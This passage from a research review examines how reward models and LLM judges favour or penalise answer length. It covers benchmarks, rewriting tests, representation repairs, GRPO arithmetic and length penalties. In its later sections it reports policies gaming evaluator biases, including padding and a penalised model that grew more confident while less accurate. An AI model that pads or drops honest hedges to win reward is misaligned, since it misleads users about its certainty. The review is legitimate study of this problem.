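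Hu and colleagues instead proposed AdapAlpaca, a version of the benchmark that matches the length of the reference answer to that of the answer under test. This avoids having to estimate an effect of length. But AdapAlpaca compares long answers only with other long answers, so it cannot show whether a short one would have been enough.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, in 2026 the Arena still ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model and uses additional features for style control. It counts only votes that visitors cast before they learn the models' names. Chen, Chiang and Li extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), and announced that they would add it to every category of the leaderboard. They repeat the warning that the analysis is observational and that cheerful answers may also be better ones. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes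 a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

### How much models write when a short answer is enough

A leaderboard can't show whether a particular answer is too long, because it compares answers with each other and not with what the user needed. YapBench, a benchmark that Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, compares each answer with a fixed baseline. For each of 304 prompts, they wrote the shortest answer they judged correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that baseline, with a minimum of zero.

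There are three kinds of prompts. Some are meaningless or vague, such as a row of dots or the word "help", and call for a brief request to clarify. Others are factual questions with one short answer, and the rest ask for one line of code or one command. Borisov and colleagues take the median excess for each kind and average the three medians. They tested 76 models or model settings available by the end of 2025. Some of their results follow.

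| Model | Vague input | Factual question | One-line code | Average excess (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 16 words more than necessary and GLM-4.5 nearly 240, assuming about six characters a word, including the space. The least wordy model overall, GPT-3.5 Turbo, dates from 2023. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it gave only the name, while DeepSeek V3.2 added Jupiter's diameter, mass and composition and a note on the Great Red Spot. These facts add information, as Hu and colleagues use the term, but were not needed to answer the question.

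Many models are concise on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 had the smallest excess length of any model tested on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but its excess on vague input was 272.5 characters. When a user typed only "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, the element molybdenum, the angle of rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking what the user had in mind. A single length adjustment could not account for these differences.

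The scores depend on how strictly a sufficient answer is defined. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, one worked example uses "0" as the baseline, so even "0°C" counts as too long. Some users may also welcome an extra sentence about Jupiter, and the benchmark doesn't measure which answer they would prefer. These objections matter less when an answer is several hundred characters too long. The models also ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company usually gives its chatbot, so they may be more concise in a finished product.

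Borisov and colleagues find that newer models tend to write slightly more, but the correlation between release date and excess length is only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between models. Excess length can also fall sharply between successive versions from one developer. GLM-4.6 averaged 931 excess characters, somewhat fewer than GLM-4.5, and GLM-4.7 averaged only 66. The benchmark does not show what the developer changed.

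## Tests that change an answer's length and hold its content fixed

Rewriting tests compare how a reward model or an LLM judge responds to a short and a long version of the same answer, a comparison that can't be made in a live appeal. The main difficulty is keeping the content the same in both versions.

### How researchers make and check the rewrites

The crudest method is repetition. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models that grade each step of a mathematical solution, and lengthened some steps by duplicating them. Duplication adds no information, but hardly anyone writes that way, so a grader might react differently to ordinary wordiness.

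Most researchers use a language model to pad the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told GPT-4-Turbo to add redundant phrases but no new information. In one short solution, a magazine cost half as much as a $4 book. In the padded version, the price was "interestingly enough" exactly half, and there was a separate sentence about the book's price tag.

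With looser instructions, a model may add information when it lengthens an answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else. In their example, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. An evaluator may prefer the long version for this added information rather than its length.

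The rewriting model also leaves traces of its own style. To cancel these out, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen each answer and then shorten the result, and the evaluators compared these two rewrites instead of comparing one with the original. The second rewrite doesn't solve the problem of added facts, because GPT-4o may drop them again when it shortens the text.

Someone therefore has to check the rewrites. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had a model add only a few explanatory or linking phrases, and human raters confirmed that the quality had not changed. Automatic checks take less work but can also be biased. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared two checks on rewritten reasoning. On one group of benchmarks, the first check accepted verbose rewrites 18 to 32 percentage points less often than concise ones, while the second,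 an LLM judge, accepted them 2 to 34 points more often. The choice of check changed the results for one model on school maths problems, where verbose reasoning seemed to help by 3.1 points under the first check and not at all under the second. If a researcher uses an LLM to check rewrites for a test of LLM judges, the check may share the bias that the test is meant to measure.

### Reward models that favour length and reward models that punish it

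*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, a small language model wrote an incorrect solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias would score the short and expanded correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

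The table shows how often each reward model did so. The last two columns give the results after Fein and colleagues repaired the models.

| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution long | Short, after repair | Long, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
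| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance at picking the correct solution when the two were about equally long. It usually chose the longer text, so a test using only the long solutions would have ranked it the best of the five at mathematics.

The four newer models instead favored shorter answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the correct solution 25 points less often when it was long, which left it not far above chance. Fein and colleagues point out that the newer models' developers selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Developers might want a mild bias against padding, but this one was strong enough to make wrong answers score above correct ones.

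Some of that drop may be justified. A small model wrote the additions in the long versions, with instructions to give more explanation, thorough detail and additional context, so the content was not strictly fixed. Any errors in the additions would justify a lower score from a reward model. Such errors can't explain DeBERTa's result, however, because they should have lowered its accuracy on long solutions too.

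Some reward models favor longer answers and others favor shorter ones, so no standard correction will suit them all. Subtracting points for length would reduce the bias in DeBERTa but increase it in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Developers also can't tell which way a model is biased from ordinary score records. On RewardBench2, a general benchmark of existing answers, all four newer models gave higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers there may be better, or may respond to prompts that attract high scores. The same models gave longer answers lower scores when the researchers compared answers to one problem and knew which was correct.

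### Removing the length direction

The repair changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of thousands of numbers that its last layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over the long correct solutions, did the same for the short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is a direction, p, that roughly stands for "longer". For any new answer with the list h, they then removed the part that lies along p:

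h_new = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. In a two-dimensional example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (5, 5), then p · h is 3 + 4 = 7, and the part to remove is 7p, or (4.2, 5.6). Subtracting it leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along p. The last layer scores what remains, and the model does not need retraining.

This worked well for three of the newer models. The gap between short and long solutions shrank from 25 points to 6.4 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and from about 14 to 3 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, while accuracy on short solutions hardly changed. Skywork-Llama-8B barely improved. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

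The gap also closed for DeBERTa, but only because its accuracy on long solutions fell to chance. This counts as a success under Fein and colleagues' definition, since length no longer affects the result. But DeBERTa's preference for length had been hiding a lack of mathematical ability, which the repair could not fix.

Removing one direction may also remove too little or too much. After the repair, a simple classifier could no longer tell long solutions from short ones inside AllenAI-Llama-8B, but it still did so fairly well inside Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, so the smaller model stores length in more than one direction. Because the long solutions contained extra explanation, removing p probably also makes a model less sensitive to explanation. That matters little when the final number determines whether a solution is correct, but it could matter more for an essay or a legal argument.

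Xu and colleagues found similar directions for several kinds of bias inside three open LLM judges. Pushing a judge's internal state along such a direction reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and pushing it the opposite way restored the original scores on altered ones. Pushes of the same size in random directions had about a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that the directions influence the scores rather than just correlate with them.

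### What people choose when they see the same pairs

Visitors to Arena chose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found the opposite when people compared short and long versions of the same answer. Three paid annotators compared the versions for 100 questions from the site. They preferred the longer version in 33.7 per cent of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. Four reward models scored the longer version higher 60.1 per cent of the time.

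This supports the information explanation for human evaluators, since most people would rather not have extra words that add little new information. However, the annotators had to justify each choice in writing, unlike Arena visitors, so they may have read more carefully. People who skim could still be using length as a shortcut.

The human verdicts are an unreliable standard, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues scored a 3–0 vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two-thirds. Average agreement on length was 71.9 per cent, so only about one pair in six can have been unanimous. Some of the apparent conflict between models and people reflects disagreement among people about how much explanation is too much.

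To find out where the models' preference came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, on which all four had been trained. The five features they studied, including length, lists and jargon, had on average a slight negative correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36). They conclude that reward models exaggerate small patterns in their training data. The clearest such patterns concern lists and jargon. When only one answer used jargon, for example, it won 54.4 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker for length, which had about the same correlation with human choices in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, where people leaned towards the short version. The models' preference for long answers is therefore hard to explain by long answers winning more often in the training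 data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on counterfactual pairs, in which GPT-4o had lengthened the rejected answer. The original verdicts were kept, so the padded answer always lost. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the models chose the longer version 15.2 points less often, and their scores on a general benchmark stayed about the same. Their disagreement with the annotators fell by only 3.4 points. The margin of error for that change ran from −17.8 to +11.0, so disagreement may not have fallen at all.

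These two figures allow a rough estimate of what the models learned. If every changed verdict went from the long version to the short one, about 9.3 of the 15.2 points brought the models into line with people and 5.9 took them out of line, for a net gain of 3.4. On this estimate, 39 per cent of the changes were in pairs where people had preferred the longer version, close to the 33.7 per cent of such pairs in the whole set. Training had weakened the models' preference for length but apparently had not taught them to recognise when length was useless. A training set in which the longer answer always loses does little to teach that distinction, and more such data might produce the overshoot that Fein and colleagues observed.

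### Graders of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the whole. Zheng and colleagues lengthened steps, either by duplicating them or by having the language model DeepSeek-V3 paraphrase them, and found that such models gave the longer versions higher scores. The information explanation can't easily account for the higher scores of the duplicated steps, because duplication adds no information.

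The grader's preference for length also affected which solutions it chose. Zheng and colleagues scored each solution by its weakest step, so a low score for one terse but correct step could rule out an otherwise good solution. They corrected the scores with a length penalty and a second model trained to estimate the effect of wordiness, then had the grader choose the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B. Average accuracy on two sets of maths problems rose from 57.9 to 61.5 per cent, and the chosen solutions were 41 per cent shorter. When two weaker models wrote the solutions, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

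Manakul and colleagues provide weaker evidence of the same kind. Their audio judges preferred the longer of two answers that voters had called equal. The researchers chose existing answers instead of rewriting them, so the longer ones could differ in other ways. They tested only comparisons of wording because a longer spoken answer may also contain words that are harder to pronounce.

### LLM judges in late 2026

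Lukassen and colleagues tested five LLM judges released in 2026, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 500 maths and science questions. Each question had two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and the judges had instructions to ignore length. The researchers padded the less clear answer in one test and the clearer answer in another. They also sent each original pair twice, because a judge's verdict sometimes changes even when the input stays the same. If 2 per cent of verdicts change on repetition and 12 per cent after padding, the effect of padding is 10 percentage points. They counted a bias only when they were confident that the effect exceeded 5 points.

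All five judges were biased against padding when the better answer was padded, whereas the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. Lukassen and colleagues took most of their material from an earlier benchmark that had padded only the worse answer. In that test, a judge biased against padding picks the better answer and looks unbiased. To detect both kinds of bias, researchers have to pad each answer in turn.

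It is less certain that these judges made a mistake. The better answer was better mainly because it was clearer, and padding reduces clarity. A judge that switches to the other correct answer may be evaluating the prose fairly, even though it was told to disregard length. In Fein and colleagues' test, the rival answer was wrong, so a loss of clarity could not justify switching to it.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74 per cent of the pairs they decided. The researchers then had the models rewrite the summaries until each was within 10 per cent of a target word count, and the figure fell to about 57 per cent. The drop shows that the judges' preference had something to do with length, but a longer summary can also cover more of the article, and trimming it removes facts as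 well as padding.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, but warns that it used only one set of instructions and one measure of the effect. Newer judges seem to favor padding less than early ones did. Their preferences still depend on the task, so a judge that shows little length bias on chat questions may still show it on summaries.

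### LLM judges and legal argument

Nobody appears to have tested whether the length of a legal argument sways an LLM judge. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists verbosity among the known biases of LLM judges and describes the effect of these biases in judicial settings as unexplored.

The nearest evidence comes from *Legal Research Bench* (2026), which marks AI answers to legal research questions. Models that wrote longer answers tended to get more questions fully right, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Yet GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the longest answers, at about 2,320 words. The experts' reference answers averaged 536. Much of the models' extra text consisted of headings, background law and undisputed points. *Legal Research Bench* attributes the correlation to more capable models happening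 to write more, which is the confounding explanation again, but it did not vary length to test this.

A researcher could easily run a proper test by taking both sides' briefs from a decided appeal, padding the appellant's and then the appellee's, and asking an LLM judge each time which side should win. Lawyers would have to check that the padding added no new argument. The results would apply only to LLM judges, but they could be useful to courts and law firms that use such models to summarise or compare briefs.

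### From single verdicts to training

The rewriting tests confirm the shortcut explanation for several evaluators, which respond to length, or to the wordiness that comes with it, even when the added words contribute little or nothing. The evidence is strongest for school mathematics, where the right answer is known. The tests don't measure how much a policy would pad its answers if developers trained it against one of these evaluators.

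Counting only changed verdicts can understate the problem. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight models that return a probability for each answer instead of a written verdict. Across most of their tests, irrelevant changes such as padding reversed 30 per cent of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. Like the clinicians who seemed to use length mostly to break ties, these models changed their verdicts mainly in close cases. But the probabilities often changed even when the verdict stayed the same, and in training this can change the reward and so influence the policy.

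Fein and colleagues came closer to training conditions by having each reward model pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. On maths problems, removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. For open-ended prompts, they built the direction from answers to similar prompts. In a comparison adjusted for length, four of the five repaired models picked answers that beat the original models' picks. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had gained the most from the repair in the paired test.

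They also tried an older correction that removes the link between length and score across all prompts together. On the open-ended prompts, it cut the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation was 0.116, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction. This same-prompt correlation matters more for training methods that compare a policy's answers to one prompt.

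Even this experiment leaves out the feedback that makes training different. It did not use the scores to update the model that wrote the 64 answers, so the model could not learn what the evaluator scored highly.

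## Training experiments: how a preference for length grows and what a length penalty does

Training can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one, which Wang and colleagues call "optimization amplification". In theory, the trained policy's probability for each answer is proportional to that answer's starting probability times e^(reward / β). The effect is greater when β is small, because training then holds the policy less tightly to its starting point.

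Suppose that two answers are equally good, that the starting model gives them equally often, and that the longer one scores 0.2 points higher.

| Who chooses | Odds in favour of the longer answer | Share of longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator with this bias | e^0.2, or 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| The trained policy, β = 0.1 | e^2, or 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| The trained policy, β = 0.02 | e^10, or about 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

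Dividing the score by β raises the annotator's odds to the tenth power when β is 0.1, and to the fiftieth when β is 0.02. A bias that is hard to notice in a few hundred human judgments can therefore determine almost every answer the policy produces.

Two reward models that rank all answers identically can train different policies, because the size of the scores also matters. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving β. With β at 0.1, doubling the scores in this example would raise the share of longer answers from 88 to 98 per cent.

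Real training can stop well short of this end point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model for 600 steps with β at 0.02 and no length penalty. Their reward model tended to score longer answers to the same prompt higher, yet the average answer grew only from 192 to 204 tokens. They capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for growth. The formula gives the direction and limit of the pressure, but doesn't predict how far a particular run will go.

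### Longer answers in real training runs

Other experiments found stronger growth. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that training on human preferences greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the data. Park and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Their models wrote longer answers than those in the training data, so they had not merely copied the typical length of the preferred answers.

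A DPO policy has an implied reward, which researchers can calculate from how much more probable each answer has become since the start of training. Park and colleagues found that this reward was only weakly related to length on data like the training pairs, but substantially related to it on answers the trained policy had written. Checking only the original data would therefore have missed most of the link with length.

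Replacing a general preference with a checklist does not necessarily stop answers from getting longer. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a model against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. Judges who did not use the rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete than the starting model's, but less correct, relevant and concise. This result comes from a single training run, but the mechanism is plausible, since an extra paragraph can earn a point and rarely loses one.

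### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Answers can also grow when the evaluator has no preference for length at all. In 2025 researchers traced part of the growth to the arithmetic of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular algorithm for training models to reason. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

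The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In its original form, it also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this division treats long and short answers differently.

Suppose a group has two correct answers, which earn 1 each, and two wrong ones, which earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. This advantage is divided by the answer's length in tokens. If the wrong answers have 200 and 1,000 tokens, each token gets −0.005 in the short one and −0.001 in the long one. Training discourages the long wrong answer only a fifth as strongly per token, so the policy drifts towards long answers when it is wrong. Among correct answers,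 dividing by length favours short ones.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using competition maths questions and a checker that graded only the final answer. With standard GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the gains in reward had slowed. The researchers then removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. This version stopped the runaway growth and made wrong answers to test questions substantially shorter, while accuracy did not fall. They also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length.

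Later papers disagree about how much this matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects on correct and wrong answers roughly cancel out within a GRPO step, so the bias usually has little influence. In GSPO, a related algorithm, correct answers dominate the updates and the same division makes responses shorter. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard training questions produce more wrong answers, which favours longer responses until the model can solve most of the questions. Both accounts can be true if the net effect depends on how often the model is right.

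A small measurement in *R²PO* (2026) fits the predicted pattern. After 100 steps of standard GRPO, the average length of wrong answers rose from 281 to 295 tokens, while that of correct answers stayed at about 212. The comparison used only 100 school maths questions, so the 14-token rise could easily be chance.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the Dr. GRPO repair reduces the bias but makes the updates noisier. Another common choice gives every token in the group the same weight. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that with this choice, wrong answers count for more in total than correct ones if they are longer on average. Averaging within each answer removes that imbalance but gives a 50-token answer as much weight as a 5,000-token one.

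Answers may therefore grow longer because of this arithmetic, or because the reasoning needs more steps, even if the evaluator is unbiased. To attribute the growth to evaluator bias, a researcher has to compare runs that differ only in how they reward answers.

### Repairs to the reward

The simplest fix is a length penalty. It takes little compute and doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it penalizes useful and useless tokens equally. Park and colleagues built one into DPO. In one setting, a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's summaries to reference summaries about 56 per cent of the time without the penalty and about 45 per cent with it. Miao and colleagues (2025) found a different problem when they tested a penalty on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals, which a length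 penalty does not discourage.

Another repair separates length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the model two heads, which are final layers that each produce a score. One head is trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and only the second is used to train the policy. When Bu and colleagues (2025) tried ODIN, its policy wrote shorter answers than an uncorrected one (206 tokens against 261) but won 28 per cent of comparisons and lost 31 per cent. Discarding the length head also more than doubled the reward model's failures on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

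Bu and colleagues therefore kept the length head and trained the model to set its weight for each prompt. The resulting policy averaged 228 tokens, won 37 per cent of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28 per cent. This is a sensible way to keep useful length, but the result comes from one run. The model also has to learn which prompts need long answers from the same annotators whose preference for length is in doubt.

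Developers can also calibrate a reward model after training it. Huang and colleagues (2025) plotted scores against length, fitted a smooth curve, and subtracted it from the scores. This improved the performance of 33 reward models on a standard test by an average of 2.9 points. Policies trained by DPO on the corrected scores did about 7 to 9.5 points better in comparisons adjusted for length.

One drawback of calibration is that it assumes true quality does not depend on length. It also fits one curve to all prompts, so it can remove the overall link between score and length but leave the link within each prompt, as Fein and colleagues found. Lamparth and colleagues found that, after calibration, the four newer reward models they tested favoured shorter answers to general prompts and longer answers to maths problems. Accuracy on the maths problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent when one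 of these models chose among 64 answers.

Zheng and colleagues compared their correction for graders of maths steps with several others. The table gives the results when the grader chose among solutions by Llama-3-70B.

| Repair | Accuracy on MATH500 | Change in length of chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | – |
| Length penalty | 44.8% | −11% |
| Separate model that absorbs the length effect | 45.8% | −22% |
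| Length head with a weight for each prompt | 43.0% | +7% |
| Calibration with a fitted curve | 39.0% | +6% |
| Zheng and colleagues' combined method | 49.2% | −44% |

The plain penalty shortened the solutions a little without reducing accuracy. Calibration made the choices longer and less accurate, the opposite of its purpose. Developers had designed most of the rival methods for whole chat answers, so those methods may still work there despite their poor results here. The results do show that a repair may not work with a new kind of evaluator. The comparison also involved only choosing among finished solutions, so it didn't test how a policy would adapt to the repaired scores.

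### Penalising only correct answers

Training for mathematics and programming allows a more selective penalty, because a checker can tell which answers are correct. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form:

reward = 1 − γ × length, if the answer is correct
reward = 0, if it is wrong

As long as γ is small, the model can't gain reward by giving up early, because a short wrong answer gets no reward for being short. But if γ is 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens gets a reward of −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer gets.

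Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested a version that avoids this problem:

reward = 1 − α × s, if the answer is correct

Here s rises from 0 to 1 as an answer goes from much shorter to much longer than the average correct answer to the same question. With α at 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8, and no correct answer earns less than 0.6. The penalty adapts to the question, because a long proof is compared only with other correct proofs of the same result.

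*ExpThink* (2026) shows that too harsh a length penalty can sharply reduce accuracy. When wordy correct answers earned nothing, the same as wrong ones, the model learned to write very short and mostly wrong answers. Accuracy fell to 7.92 per cent on problems from the AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, and to 43.6 per cent on the easier MATH-500 set, far below the model's level before this training. Compared with the chosen setting, a much milder penalty, which let wordy correct answers keep 0.7 of the reward, raised accuracy by two to seven points on most tests but made answers more than 50 per cent longer.

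A moderate penalty may raise accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with several kinds and strengths of penalty, and often found that accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. In the clearest case, the best penalised version of a four-billion-parameter model solved 24.7 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the unpenalised version solved 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000. That penalty was a different type, which grows stronger on questions the model usually gets right and also applies to wrong answers. On another model, the unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

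Some of the extra tokens were useful, however. Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. It was correct more often as length grew, even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising or begun to fall. Longer reasoning also made the model's other answers vary more. A user who takes one answer may gain from a length penalty that would hurt a user who samples 20 and takes the majority. The best penalty strength also varied between models and methods, so finding it takes several full training runs.

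### A penalty that shortened answers and lowered accuracy

No checker can mark every answer in open-ended conversation, and a length penalty can do damage that nobody is measuring. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this in a controlled experiment. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general chat prompts with GRPO, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times with different random seeds.

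After training, they tested the models on questions from outside the training data. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. For TriviaQA, the models also had to give the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
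| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

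At its highest strength, the penalty shortened answers by 17 per cent, as intended. MMLU accuracy did not change significantly, but the model answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty had left all of these measures close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the damage rather than preference training alone. At a strength of 4, the changes were in the same direction but mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

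Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. When one bias is removed from a reward, training still pushes the model towards high scores, so the model shifts to another feature that the reward model scores highly. They argue that the new feature here was confidence. Models often hedge when they are unsure, and a length penalty discourages hedging because it adds words. Reward models discourage it too. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the accuracy of five reward models fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. All five also scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged one.

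This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Without a penalty, average confidence exceeded TriviaQA accuracy by 24 points. With a penalty strength of 8, the gap was 43 points. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence for only 4. Trivia answers are usually a few words long with or without hedging, so the loss of hedges does not obviously explain why the model got more of them wrong. The researchers did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence drove the change. The experiment is strong evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that it did so by shifting training pressure toward confidence.

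The penalties were also severe. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer 100 tokens longer than its rival matches the rival's score after a penalty of strength 4 only if evaluators would prefer it by 55 to 1. At a strength of 8, the ratio would have to be nearly 3,000 to 1. A milder penalty might have removed some padding without the damage, but the experiment did not test one.

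The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and much larger models may respond differently. The runs at the highest strength also varied widely, with a 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 29 to 52 per cent. A single LLM judge marked all the TriviaQA answers. The researchers did not count refusals, which would have been marked as wrong, but they think an increase is unlikely.

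Lawyers who shrank their type to meet a page limit, or closed up the spaces in citations to meet a word limit, also changed something the rule did not measure. But they deliberately got round the rule to keep their arguments intact. The Llama model's shift required no such intention, because training reinforced whatever scored well, and the model became less accurate.

### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

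Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed test set of answers that other models or people have already written. They may confirm that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still picks the better answer in most pairs. Lamparth and colleagues proved that developers cannot use any score calculated from such a set to reliably distinguish a cured bias from one that has moved, even if they know the true quality of every answer.

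However, training uses the answers that a particular policy writes, which change as the policy learns, rather than those in the test set. Suppose a repaired reward model ignores length but still gives 0.2 extra points to an answer that sounds certain. If the starting model sounds certain in half its answers, training with β at 0.1 would raise that share to 88 per cent. If it already sounds certain in every answer, the same bonus would change nothing. The reward model's test result is the same in both cases, because the test set contains neither model's answers.

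The formal proof works in a similar way. It keeps the reward model, the repair and the test set the same and changes only the starting policy. With one policy, the repair succeeds. With the other three, it either improves quality but also shifts an unwanted feature, shifts an unwanted feature without improving quality, or lowers quality without shifting anything else. Every test-set score is the same in all four cases. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in practice.

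Test sets that record only which answer wins also miss changes in the size of the scores. If a repair halves every score, the ranking and the reward model's accuracy stay the same, but the policy behaves as though β had doubled. In the example, the share of answers that sound certain would be 73 per cent instead of 88.

Fixed test sets are still useful. Wen and colleagues (2025), whom Lamparth's group cites, trained policies against ten reward models and compared the results with the reward models' scores on a standard test set. The rank correlation was 0.61 for policies trained with PPO, so the test gives a fair idea of which reward models will work better but doesn't reliably predict how well any one of them will work.

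To tell whether a repair removed a bias or moved it to another feature, developers have to compare answers produced under the original and repaired rewards. They can produce each set with a short training run or by having the reward model choose the best of many answers from a fixed policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring true quality along with changes in features the repair did not target, at least confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and repeating the test with a second, unrelated starting model. If quality rises and the other features don't change, the repair has worked, at least by those measurements. If quality stalls or falls while another feature changes, the bias has probably moved.

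Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs to preference training and found that none had been published with all the evidence needed to certify success. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, though for two of them this appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. One of those two removes a length direction and was developed by a team that included several of the same researchers. It lowered quality with one of five reward models. Another 12 repairs improved the trained policy on some measure of quality, but their developers did not report enough about side effects to rule out that the bias had moved elsewhere. For the remaining 13, the published results did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a trained policy.

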